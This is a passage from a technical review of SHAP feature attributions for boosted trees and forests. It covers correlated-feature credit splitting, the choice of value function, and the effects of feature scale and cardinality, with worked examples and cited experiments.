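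Matching the total number of trees is an imperfect control. The figure of 15,000 matches the 200 models of about 75 trees each that were trained for DASH, the paper's own averaging method, but DASH averages the SHAP values of only about 12 of those models, or roughly 900 trees. The small models also stopped training early, when their validation error stopped improving. The comparison therefore varies training length and averaging as well as the trees' independence. At a correlation of 0.9, a single model with 2,000 trees had nearly the same stability as the tuned model (0.956 against 0.958) and nearly the same spread (0.236 against 0.232), so the harm does not simply grow with the number of trees.

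Stability is also an indirect measure of what happens inside a group. If every run put the ten groups in the right order but randomly shuffled the five features in each, the average rank correlation would still be 0.990. Scores below that mean features from different groups changed places. Concentration can cause this, because a feature that gets little credit in a strong group may rank below the features of a weaker one, but so can ordinary noise.

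The spread columns support the hypothesis better. Without correlation, the large model and the averaged models have almost the same spread, so the gap at higher correlations is not left over from an initial difference. As correlation increases, the large model's spread rises at every level, from 0.170 to 0.277, while the averaged models show no lasting rise. Single boosted models therefore divide credit less equally as correlation increases, and since averaging over seeds removes most of the increase, different models must favour different features. Retuning the large model's depth and learning rate at a correlation of 0.9 raised its stability from 0.938 to 0.948 but did not improve its spread, which was 0.271.

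The effect is moderate. Five equal features would each get 20% of their group's credit, and a spread of 0.277 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points around that. Credit was much more concentrated in the Howso experiment, where one of two almost identical features received all of it. Column sampling probably accounts for some of the difference, since the large model drew at most half of the columns for each tree.

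Caraker and colleagues repeated the comparison with a target that contains a square, a product and a sine wave. With this target, the large model's stability does fall steadily, from 0.913 without correlation to 0.755 at a correlation of 0.95. The averaged models' stability also falls, from 0.935 to 0.859. The gap between them stays between 0.02 and 0.03 up to a correlation of 0.7 and then widens to 0.10, much as in the linear case. They suggest that models of a nonlinear target each learn different interactions between features, which would make the models disagree for a reason other than first-mover bias.

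### How large should the imbalance be?

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three authors, predicts that the first feature used gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as any other member of its group, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This ratio is 1.33 at $\rho = 0.5$, 5.26 at 0.9 and 10.26 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

The formula depends on an assumption about split counts. Once a model has used A, the part of B that A does not already explain has variance $1-\rho^2$. The paper treats A's strength as still 1 and divides $T$ splits in proportion:

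$$n_A=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_B=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

A further axiom makes importance proportional to the number of splits, which gives the ratio. The paper's computer-checked proof shows that the ratio follows from the axioms, but whether boosted trees satisfy the axioms has to be tested empirically. The paper lists three conditions for the split counts: the root split captures the main signal, later trees fit what is left, and the choice of feature in each tree is roughly independent of earlier choices, which requires a small learning rate.

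The argument's weak point is that it subtracts the shared signal from B but leaves A at full strength, although a tree that splits on A also removes some of A's signal. In the linear example with equal features, a step on A multiplies A's covariance with the residual by $1-\eta$ and B's by $1-\eta\rho$, so A loses more. The counts also add up to $T$ only for a pair of features. For a group of five at $\rho=0.9$, they add up to about $1.5T$, but $T$ one-split trees contain only $T$ splits.

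To check the prediction, *The Attribution Impossibility* counted splits in XGBoost models of 100 trees. The data had 2,000 rows and two groups of five features, and each setting used 30 seeds:

| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 (one split) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
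| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At high correlation, the predicted ratio is far too large. At $\rho=0.9$ the formula predicts 5.26, but the measured ratio is 1.99 for one-split trees and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. The models used a learning rate of 1, far above the small rates the derivation assumes, so the experiment doesn't test the formula under the conditions it was derived for.

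For one-split trees, the formula needs a correction because a split captures only part of a feature's signal. Cutting a normally distributed variable at its median and replacing each half with its average keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. The corrected ratio is $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction captured. Fitting $\alpha$ to the one-split results gives 0.60, close to 0.64, and the curve explains 89% of the variation. But with $\alpha=2/\pi$, the correction also caps the ratio at 2.75, even for perfect correlation. Exact copies under a fixed tie-breaking rule have an infinite ratio when every column is available, which the formula can't produce because it leaves out ties.

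In deeper trees, correlation accounts for little of the imbalance. At depth 10, the ratio is 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3 and rises to 2.62 at 0.95. The paper attributes the high ratio at low correlation to overfitting, with later splits in each tree repeating the feature at the root. Trees of depth 3 have the most even counts at every correlation. The paper's explanation is that their lower splits use other members of the group, which fits the calculation above, where B became the better choice after a root split on A.

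Split counts are also only a rough stand-in for SHAP values. The proportionality axiom requires the ratio of SHAP importance to number of splits to be the same for every feature in a model. On a breast-cancer data set, the paper found that this ratio varied by about 35% of its mean for one-split trees and by 60% to 66% for deeper ones. Early splits usually change the predictions more than late ones, so two features can have similar split counts and quite different SHAP scores.

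### Random forests and the lasso

Each tree in a random forest fits the original target, not the residuals of earlier trees, on its own random sample of the rows, so a split on A in one tree has no effect on the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that the members of a correlated group should therefore have equal expected split counts, with a ratio that approaches 1 as the forest grows. If each of 500 trees uses either A or B with equal probability, each feature's count typically deviates from 250 by about 11. Counts of 261 and 239 give a ratio of 1.09. With 50,000 trees, the same calculation gives 1.01.

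*How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) reports that when features are strongly correlated, analysts often consider split-based importance more adequate from a forest than from boosting, because boosting fits its trees in sequence. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) concludes from theoretical results that equivalent features should share their group's importance equally, but notes the drawback that members of larger groups get smaller scores. If five interchangeable features share an importance of 10, each gets 2 and ranks below an unrelated feature with a score of 3, even though the group carries more information. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes correlated features as partly masking one another's importance in forests too.

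Training trees independently does not guarantee equal shares either, because it removes the influence of earlier trees but not a preference that all the trees have in common. If a forest can use every column at every split and always breaks ties in favour of the earlier column, the first of two exact copies gets all the credit in every tree. With column sampling, the first copy's share of the trees is the same $1/(2-r)$ as in boosting, because that calculation did not use residuals. At a sampling fraction of one half, the copies' shares approach 67% and 33% as the forest grows.

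Caraker and colleagues included one forest in their simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, its stability was 0.978, as high as that of the averaged boosted models, but its top five features overlapped by only 0.375 between repetitions, compared with about 0.55 for the tuned boosted model. It also predicted much worse, with an error of 0.957 against 0.613. They attribute these results to the forest settling on a stable but inaccurate ranking, which explains the poor accuracy better than it explains why the top five changed so much.

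At the other extreme, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the lasso an infinite ratio at any correlation above zero, arguing that its penalty keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. The paper did not test this claim, which is too strong. The lasso does set B's coefficient to zero when $y=A+\varepsilon$, but when $y=(A+B)/2$, with $\rho=0.9$ and a penalty of 0.1 on the absolute size of each coefficient, the exact solution gives both features a coefficient of 0.447, a ratio of 1. In the gene-expression experiment of Chen, Janizek and colleagues, the lasso also tended to keep a few genes from each group rather than one.

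When two columns are exact copies, every way of dividing a positive coefficient between them gives the same predictions and the same lasso penalty, as long as neither share is negative. The division that a user sees therefore depends on the solver.

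## Do all versions of SHAP give the same answer, and is any of them wrong?

Interventional SHAP and path-dependent TreeSHAP, the versions analysts commonly run on trees, give the neglected copy zero credit, while conditional SHAP gives it half. The three differ only in the value function, the rule that sets the model's expected prediction when only some features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide predictions among features, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in computing Shapley values.

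### Three value functions

Let $x$ be the row to explain and $S$ the set of known features. Interventional SHAP keeps the known values and takes the rest from a background sample, whether or not they fit the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features of a random background row. Conditional SHAP averages the prediction only over rows that share the known values:

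$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Path-dependent TreeSHAP works through each tree from the top. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that $x$ would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the numbers of training rows, $n_L$ and $n_R$, that went left and right:

$$v_{\text{path}}(S)=\frac{n_L\,v_L(S)+n_R\,v_R(S)}{n_L+n_R}$$

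The terms $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the results of applying the same procedure to the two branches. The value for the whole model is the sum of the values for its trees.

In the ten-tree house model, which splits only on metres, a house of 100 square metres gets these expected predictions and SHAP values:

| Version | Neither known | Metres known | Feet known | Both known | SHAP, metres | SHAP, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
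| Interventional | 15 | 19.5 | 15 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent | 15 | 19.5 | 15 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 15 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The versions differ only when feet is known and metres is not. Interventional SHAP fills in metres from all four houses, which gives the average of 15. Path-dependent TreeSHAP puts half the weight on each side of every split on metres and also gives 15. Conditional SHAP averages only over houses of 1,076 square feet, which all measure 100 square metres, so it gives 19.5. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through the interventional and conditional versions for two identical binary features and get the same pattern.

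Conditional SHAP uses only the model's predictions on rows that can occur, so two models that agree on those rows get the same scores. If feature B is an exact copy of feature A, the models $A$, $B$ and $2A-B$ make identical predictions on real data, and conditional SHAP gives each feature half the credit in all three. For a row one unit above the average, the interventional SHAP scores for A and B are 1 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 1 in the second, and 2 and −1 in the third. With exact copies, the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the conditional SHAP scores.

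### When the copy is imperfect

Now let A and B be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the model again be $f=A$. Someone who knows only B expects A to be $\rho B$. The conditional SHAP values are then

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[A+(A-\rho B)\bigr]=A-\tfrac{\rho}{2}B,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12\bigl[\rho B+0\bigr]=\tfrac{\rho}{2}B$$

Interventional SHAP still gives A all the credit and B none. The conditional scores have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1-3\rho^2/4}$ and $\rho/2$. Both are normally distributed around zero, so their global SHAP importance is proportional to these standard deviations:

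| Correlation | Standard deviation, A's score | Standard deviation, B's score | B's share of global importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

If a retrained model uses B instead of A, the two features swap scores. The feature the model uses ranks first at every correlation below 1, so the order still depends on which feature the learner chose, and conditional SHAP is still subject to the conflict between faithful and stable rankings. But the gap between the two scores is much smaller than under interventional SHAP and would be hard to detect at a correlation of 0.99.

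The scores change because, at $\rho=0.9$, the models $A$ and $B$ make different predictions for most rows. They can still be equally accurate. For example, if the target is $(A+B)/2$ plus noise, a model that uses only $A$ has the same expected error as one that uses only $B$.

Scores for single rows can look stranger than the global ranking. At $\rho=0.9$, a row with $A=1$ and $B=1.4$ gets a conditional score of 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, although the model ignores B. B's score is larger in magnitude than A's whenever A lies between 0 and $\rho B$, which is the case in about 36% of rows.

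### One function, two trees, two rankings

In the house example, path-dependent TreeSHAP matched interventional SHAP because the trees used only one feature. The two can differ when a tree splits on several dependent features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute exactly the same function but whose features path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks differently.

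The function has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each between −1 and 1. It equals 2.03 when $X_2$ is negative. When $X_2$ is positive, it equals 1 for negative $X_1$ and 2 for positive $X_1$. The first tree splits on $X_2$, then splits the positive branch on $X_1$. The second tree splits on $X_1$, then splits both branches on $X_2$. Both features are negative in 33% of rows and both are positive in 39%. Only $X_1$ is negative in 27%, and only $X_2$ is negative in 1%.

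For rows where only $X_1$ is negative, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1.74. The parameters that Filom and colleagues chose give these values, if the features are independent within each of the four regions (only the conditional row needs that assumption):

| Version | Expected prediction, only $X_1$ known | Expected prediction, only $X_2$ known | SHAP, $X_1$ | SHAP, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
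| Interventional, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Path-dependent, first tree | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

In absolute value, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $X_1$ about twice as much credit as $X_2$ in the first tree and less than two thirds as much in the second. The global ranking also reverses. Averaged over all rows, $X_1$ and $X_2$ score 0.33 and 0.26 in the first tree, and 0.28 and 0.31 in the second. Interventional SHAP gives 0.34 and 0.32 for both trees.

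The difference comes from the expected predictions. In the first tree, when only $X_2$ is known, the row follows the branch where $X_2$ is positive. The training counts there reflect how $X_1$ is distributed among such rows, so the expected prediction, 1.59, matches conditional SHAP. When only $X_1$ is known, the branches of the root split on $X_2$ are weighted by their overall proportions. These ignore the relationship between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the expected prediction, 1.35, matches interventional SHAP. The second tree reverses the order of the splits, so $X_1$ gets the conditional treatment instead of $X_2$.

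A greedy learner could plausibly build either tree. Splitting the root on $X_2$ leaves a variance of 0.160 within the branches, and splitting it on $X_1$ leaves 0.158, so a slightly different training sample could change the choice. More data would make the choice of tree more predictable, but Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent TreeSHAP does not converge to either of the other versions even on very large data sets. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with identical predictions, in which the same feature's path-dependent score is positive in one tree and negative in the other.

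Of the three versions, path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore has the weakest claim to be correct. Its scores can change while every prediction stays the same, so they describe neither the function alone nor the data alone. Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree" (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019). That distribution depends on the order of the splits.

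Path-dependent TreeSHAP agrees with interventional SHAP on the training data when the features are independent or when no tree uses more than one feature. In many boosted models, though, trees use far more than one. Filom and colleagues trained models on a superconductivity data set with 81 features and found that the average tree used 25 of them in XGBoost, 23 in LightGBM and 7.5 in CatBoost. In an XGBoost model for another data set with 40 features, the average tree used only two. These counts don't measure how much mixing features within trees changes the scores.

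Many users never choose between the versions. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default setting for trees is "auto", and the path-dependent mode needs no background data because it can use training counts stored in the model. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, note that the library defaults to the interventional version whenever the user supplies background data. Another Python library for Shapley values, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent version. Two analysts can therefore get different rankings from the same model if only one of them supplies background data.

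"Conditional" SHAP can refer to two different methods. Laberge and Pequignot call the path-dependent version "Conditional TreeSHAP". Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also class it as a conditional method, and add that it can't give credit to features absent from the trees. "Conditional" TreeSHAP scores may therefore be zero for the neglected copy, whereas conditional SHAP in the strict sense would give it half the credit.

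### Should the scores describe the model or the data?

The original SHAP paper defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that this definition was wrong and that the interventional expectations are the right choice. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone. Changing the feet entry has no effect on the output of the metres model, so feet should get a SHAP value of zero. This argument concerns only the model, so it makes no causal claim about houses. Janzing and colleagues also warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectations.

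Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar objection through an axiom they call Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature that never affects the model's output. Shapley's theorem guarantees zero credit only for a feature that never changes the value function. With two exact copies, the conditional value function changes when feet becomes known, so feet gets credit without violating the theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a lasso to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had coefficients of zero, but conditional SHAP still gave them nonzero scores.

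In an audit of the model, the correct score for an unused feature is zero. Filom and colleagues point out that US lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. If the model doesn't use a feature, changing that feature could not have changed the decision, and naming it as a reason would mislead the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from a conditional score that the model uses a forbidden feature.

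But a zero can also falsely reassure an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero. Conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features in the model, and the other features' scores fell. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, a conditional score could reveal that the model relies on proxies for it. Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks, such as a correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

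Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants attributions "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they test each case. To test the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, then set each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster in the interventional order than in the conditional order. This was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its interventional SHAP value. The experiment confirms what interventional SHAP measures, but it doesn't show which changes a real applicant could make without altering other features.

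To see which version better reflects the data, they used both to explain the lasso from their simulated drug response. Down to each position, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking did, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to genes that the lasso had left out but that were correlated with ones it used. Interventional SHAP gives unused genes a zero, which here would be a poor guide to which genes a laboratory should test next.

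Conditional SHAP explains predictions, not outcomes, so "true to the data" is still too strong a description of it. If a model equals the best possible prediction, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, where $Y$ is the target, then its conditional value function is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]$, which depends only on the data. Actual models fall short of that to some degree, and their errors affect the scores. Take the target $(A+B)/2$ plus noise again, with a correlation of 0.9 between A and B. Conditional SHAP gives A and B equal global scores if the model learns their average, but it gives A 58% of the credit if the model uses only A.

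Conditional SHAP also differs from a test of conditional relevance. Each floor-area column adds nothing once the other is known, yet each gets half the credit because it earns credit in the orders where it is revealed before its copy. Raskutti and colleagues describe the various senses of relevance as different scientific questions, not competing estimates of one quantity. On that view, scores of zero and one half for the feet column can both be right.

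Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, find serious faults in both value functions. One of their objections is that adding a redundant column can change the conditional scores of features it does not copy. In the fever example, a patient with both symptoms gets 30 points for each. With a second, identical cough column, fever's conditional score rises to 33.3 and the two cough columns get 13.3 each, or 26.7 together. Fever adds 40 points when it comes after a cough column and 20 otherwise. It comes after a cough column in half of the orders when there is one such column, and in two thirds when there are two. If the model ignores the new column, interventional SHAP gives it zero and keeps the other two scores at 30.

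### Rows that cannot occur

Interventional SHAP avoids that problem by mixing known values with unrelated background values, which can produce impossible rows. If the background sample comes from the four houses, the method may combine 120 square metres with 538 square feet, which is only 50 square metres. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, one of which is the product of the other two, so almost any value drawn for it at random will contradict the others. The model has learned nothing about such rows, but its predictions for them affect the explanations of real ones.

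Impossible rows are harmless in the metres model because it ignores the feet column, but they matter when a model combines dependent features. In the example from Filom and colleagues, only 2.5% of rows with a positive $X_1$ have a negative $X_2$. But when interventional SHAP explains a row where both are positive and treats only $X_1$ as known, it fills in a negative $X_2$ 34% of the time.

Suppose the second tree had a value of 3 instead of 2.03 in that nearly empty region, perhaps because of a few unusual training rows. The predictions for rows where both features are positive would not change, but the interventional score for $X_2$ in those rows would roughly double, from −0.18 to −0.34, because of a leaf that contains 1% of the data. The conditional score would move only from −0.08 to −0.09.

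Trees limit the damage somewhat. A single tree can return only the values of its own leaves, so an impossible row can't get an arbitrarily extreme prediction from it, as it could from a linear model with large coefficients of opposite sign. But a boosted model adds up leaf values from many trees, and an impossible row can reach a combination of leaves that no real row reaches.

People can also exploit this weakness to manipulate explanations. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that Slack and others published in 2020 on an explanation method that also breaks the dependence between features. Slack and others built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial rows the method generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

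Whether impossible rows are a fault again depends on the question. They are irrelevant to how floor area predicts price, but a company may well want to know what its program does when a clerk types metres into the feet column. Interventional SHAP scores include that behaviour, but weight it by how often the background sample produces mismatches, not by how often clerks make mistakes.

### Estimating the conditional version

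Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones. With 20 features there are more than a million such sets, and the fitted model does not supply these distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious shortcut, averaging the predictions of training rows that match the known values, fails for continuous features. If every value in a row is unique, knowing any one feature leaves only that row as a match. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over every order in which the features could be revealed gives them all the same score, including those unrelated to the target.

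They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten features' conditional scores identical. Equal conditional scores for two correlated features are therefore not, on their own, evidence that the features share information. A useful check is whether the same estimator also gives equal scores to unrelated features.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting a row as a match if it lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the known value. They found no clear way to choose this width, and changing it changed the scores of some features. Other methods model the joint distribution of the features, for example as a normal distribution or with a neural network. These methods avoid the problem of unique values, but errors in the modeled distribution cause errors in the scores.

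*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that weights predictions by the probability density of each row. Its scores add up to a difference in density-weighted predictions, which is harder to interpret than a difference in predictions. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. The density does depend on a duplicate column, so the copy that the model doesn't use could still get a nonzero score.

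Sarpong and Commey still list having to estimate these expectations as the drawback of conditional SHAP. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and ask authors to report which value function they used. For a boosted model, authors should also report the background sample for interventional SHAP, or the model of the features for conditional SHAP.

For users who want to spread credit among correlated features, changing the learner may be easier than estimating conditional SHAP. In the gene experiment, interventional SHAP on an elastic net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional SHAP on the lasso. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to estimate the conditional SHAP values, even with a method designed for linear models and normally distributed features, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

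## How do a feature's scale and number of distinct values affect its score?

A feature's scale can mean its units or the size of its effect on the target. The SHAP scores of a boosted tree model should depend on the size of the effect but not on the units. Switching floor area from square metres to square feet multiplies every value by 10.76 but doesn't change the houses or their prices, so it shouldn't change the scores. But if the target is the sum of two raw columns, the column with the wider range moves the target more and should score higher.

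### Changing a column's units

An exact split search uses a column only to order the rows. Multiplying the column by a positive number or adding a constant keeps that order, so the candidate splits and their gains stay the same. The thresholds change with the values, so new rows also take the same branches. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, list this invariance among the strengths of boosted trees. SHAP values don't change either, because they are in the units of the prediction.

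Taking the logarithm of a feature also keeps the training rows in order, but it can send new rows down a different branch. If a tree places its threshold midway between neighbouring training values of 1 and 100, the threshold is 50.5 on the raw scale, but a midpoint on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a raw value of 10. A new row with a value of 20 goes left in the first case and right in the second.

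Binning can make a transformation matter during training as well. Bins that hold equal numbers of rows keep the same rows after any increasing transformation. Equal-width bins keep the same rows after a change of units, but not after a logarithm. With ten equal-width bins for incomes between 10,000 and 10 million, everyone below about 1 million shares the first bin. After a logarithm, the same people occupy nearly seven bins, so the column offers more useful splits.

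Rounding matters mostly when a column has a large offset. XGBoost stores feature values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and times in seconds since 1970 are now so large that neighbouring 32-bit values are 128 seconds apart. Events a minute apart therefore often get the same timestamp. Counting seconds from the start of the data set avoids the problem.

Grouping values into bands is different because it discards information. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a lender that rejects a 30-year-old applicant. Age gets a high SHAP score because 30 is low compared with the other ages in the lender's data. If the explanation uses the band "under 50", age looks less important because most applicants fall in that band.

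### When a wider feature has a larger effect

Suppose the target is $y=A+C+D$, where $A$, $C$ and $D$ are independent and uniformly distributed with widths of 1, 10 and 0.1. In a model that predicts $y$ perfectly, each feature's absolute SHAP value is its distance from its mean. For a feature of width $w$, that distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $w/2$, so its average, the global SHAP importance, is $w/4$. If the feature is multiplied by a coefficient $b$ in the sum, the score is $|b|w/4$.

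| Feature | Width | Score if $y=A+C+D$ | Share of total | Score if $y=A+C/10+10D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 9.0% | 0.25 |
| C | 10 | 2.5 | 90.1% | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.9% | 0.25 |

Recording C in a unit ten times as large would reduce its width to 1 and raise its coefficient to 10, leaving its score at 2.5. In the last column of the table, the widths differ as much as before, but all three features have the same effect and the same score.

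In the LightGBM experiment by Hazard and colleagues, C had the largest scale and D the smallest, but the paper gives no formula for the target. A score for C a hundred times that of D would be correct if the target was the raw sum, but a serious error by the learner if the features had equal effects. Without the formula, we can't tell from the difference in scale whether the scores of C and D reflect LightGBM or the data. On a bar chart of the raw-sum scores, D's bar would be 1% as long as C's and would look much like the zero for the neglected copy, although no other column can replace D.

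*Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (Sun, 2022) proves that when the target is additive and the features are independent, a decomposition of the trees' predictions recovers each feature's contribution as the data and the number of trees grow without limit. Real models stop well short of this, and the shortfall affects D first.

### Why a model may never use a weak feature

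With 1,000 rows of the raw sum and a model that has already fitted A and C, the best split on D cuts its range in half. Its gain is about $nw^2/32$, or 0.31, where $n$ is the number of rows, $w$ is the width of the feature's range and $\lambda=0$. If the minimum gain $\gamma$ is 1, the learner rejects this split and D scores zero. The same formula gives 31 for A and 3,125 for C. Because gain depends on the square of the width, C has 10,000 times D's gain but 100 times its SHAP importance.

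The minimum gain makes the model sensitive to the units of the target. Multiplying $y$ by 10 multiplies every gain by 100, so the gain of D's best split rises to 31 and passes the same cutoff. Adler and Painsky note that the meaning of a minimum gain varies greatly from one data set to another. XGBoost sets it to zero by default, so this affects only users who change it.

Early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out rows stops falling, can also leave D out. At a learning rate of 0.3, it takes about 13 trees to shrink C's remaining signal to the size of D's, even if every tree fits C perfectly. By then, the benefit of more training is hard to detect. If the target has noise with a standard deviation of 1, learning D would lower the mean squared error from 1.0008 to 1. On 1,000 held-out rows, that difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0018, about twice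 the improvement.

With 10,000 rows, D's best split gains 3.1, which is above the cutoff of 1, so the model can split on D. Adding rows would not help the square-feet column, because it would still tie with the metres column at every split.

### Learners that do respond to units

A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar training rows, so its predictions depend on how it measures distance. Suppose one house differs from a new house by 2 square metres and another differs from it by 3 rooms. With area in square metres, the first house is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 3. With area in square feet, its distance becomes 21.5, and the second house is nearer.

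In the equal-effects example above, C would dominate the distance and D would barely affect it, although both affect the target equally. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge that nearest-neighbour methods may need scaled features for this reason. Their method developed from nearest neighbours, so features of different scales are a harder test for it than for LightGBM.

Penalised linear models are sensitive to a feature's units because the penalty applies to the coefficients. A coefficient on square feet is 10.76 times smaller than the equivalent coefficient on square metres. Given both columns unscaled, the lasso puts all the weight on feet, whatever the column order, because that makes the same predictions with the smallest penalty. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, gives feet about 99% of the credit.

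Standardising makes the two columns identical, but in general the choice of scaling can still affect the coefficients. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson, 2025) shows that the proportion of ones in a binary feature affects its coefficient, and that this effect depends on both the normalisation and the penalty. Scaling binary features by their variance for the lasso, or by their standard deviation for ridge regression, reduces this effect but makes the estimates more variable.

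### Why many-valued features win splits by chance

The number of distinct values in a column affects tree splits because each gap between neighbouring values is a candidate threshold. A binary column has one candidate threshold, and a column with 1,000 distinct values has 999.

*Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) shows that without regularisation no split has a negative gain on the training rows, even on pure noise. If the residuals have variance $\sigma^2$, an arbitrary split on a noise column gains $\sigma^2/2$ on average in squared-error loss. The learner keeps the best split it finds, so a column with more candidate splits is more likely to produce a large gain by chance. A binary noise column has a 5% chance of gaining more than $1.92\sigma^2$. If the 19 thresholds of a 20-valued column were independent, the chance that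 at least one did so would be 62%. The thresholds overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained boosted trees on a target equal to 0.1 times a binary feature plus noise of standard deviation 1. Two irrelevant features, one with six categories and one continuous, both had more total gain than the binary feature. If the two binary values are equally common, the real effect adds only $n/800$ to the gain of a split on the binary feature, where $n$ is the number of rows. With fewer than 400 rows, this is less than chance adds on average.

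Categorical features can gain far more by chance. Adler and Painsky explain that the usual search sorts the categories by their average target before trying splits. It can therefore put all the categories with high averages on one side, even when the averages differ only by luck. For $K$ equally common categories of pure noise, the gain is about $K\sigma^2/\pi$ when $K$ is large. With 100 categories, that is about $32\sigma^2$, or 64 times the average for an arbitrary split. The extreme case is an ID column with a separate category for every row. Some programs reduce the effect by smoothing the category averages.

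The number of distinct values also affects the scores of near-duplicate features. If one column holds age in years and another holds age in ten-year bands, every split on the bands is also available on the years. In an exact search, the best split on the bands can therefore match the best split on the years but never improve on it. This holds even when the target depends only on the band, as with a fare that changes at set ages. In that case, the higher score for years reflects the larger choice of thresholds.

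### How SHAP inherits the preference

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) found in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that forest importance was unreliable when features differed in type or number of categories. Adler and Painsky used a test adapted from theirs to measure the effect on SHAP. The data had 6,000 rows, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. Only the 10-category feature was related to the target, which had a 70% chance of being positive for half of that feature's categories and a 30% chance for the other half. The models had 100 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. Over 100 repetitions, the relevant feature got an average of 55.3% of the SHAP importance in LightGBM and 90.0% in CatBoost. Its shares of total gain were 42% and 91%.

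A rough calculation shows how noise can take so much credit from a strong signal. The first split on the relevant feature reduces squared error by about 120, against about 8 for the 100-category noise feature. After each tree that fits the signal, the gain from splitting on the relevant feature falls to 81% of its previous value. The noise feature therefore offers the better split after about 13 trees, and most of the 100 trees are built after that point.

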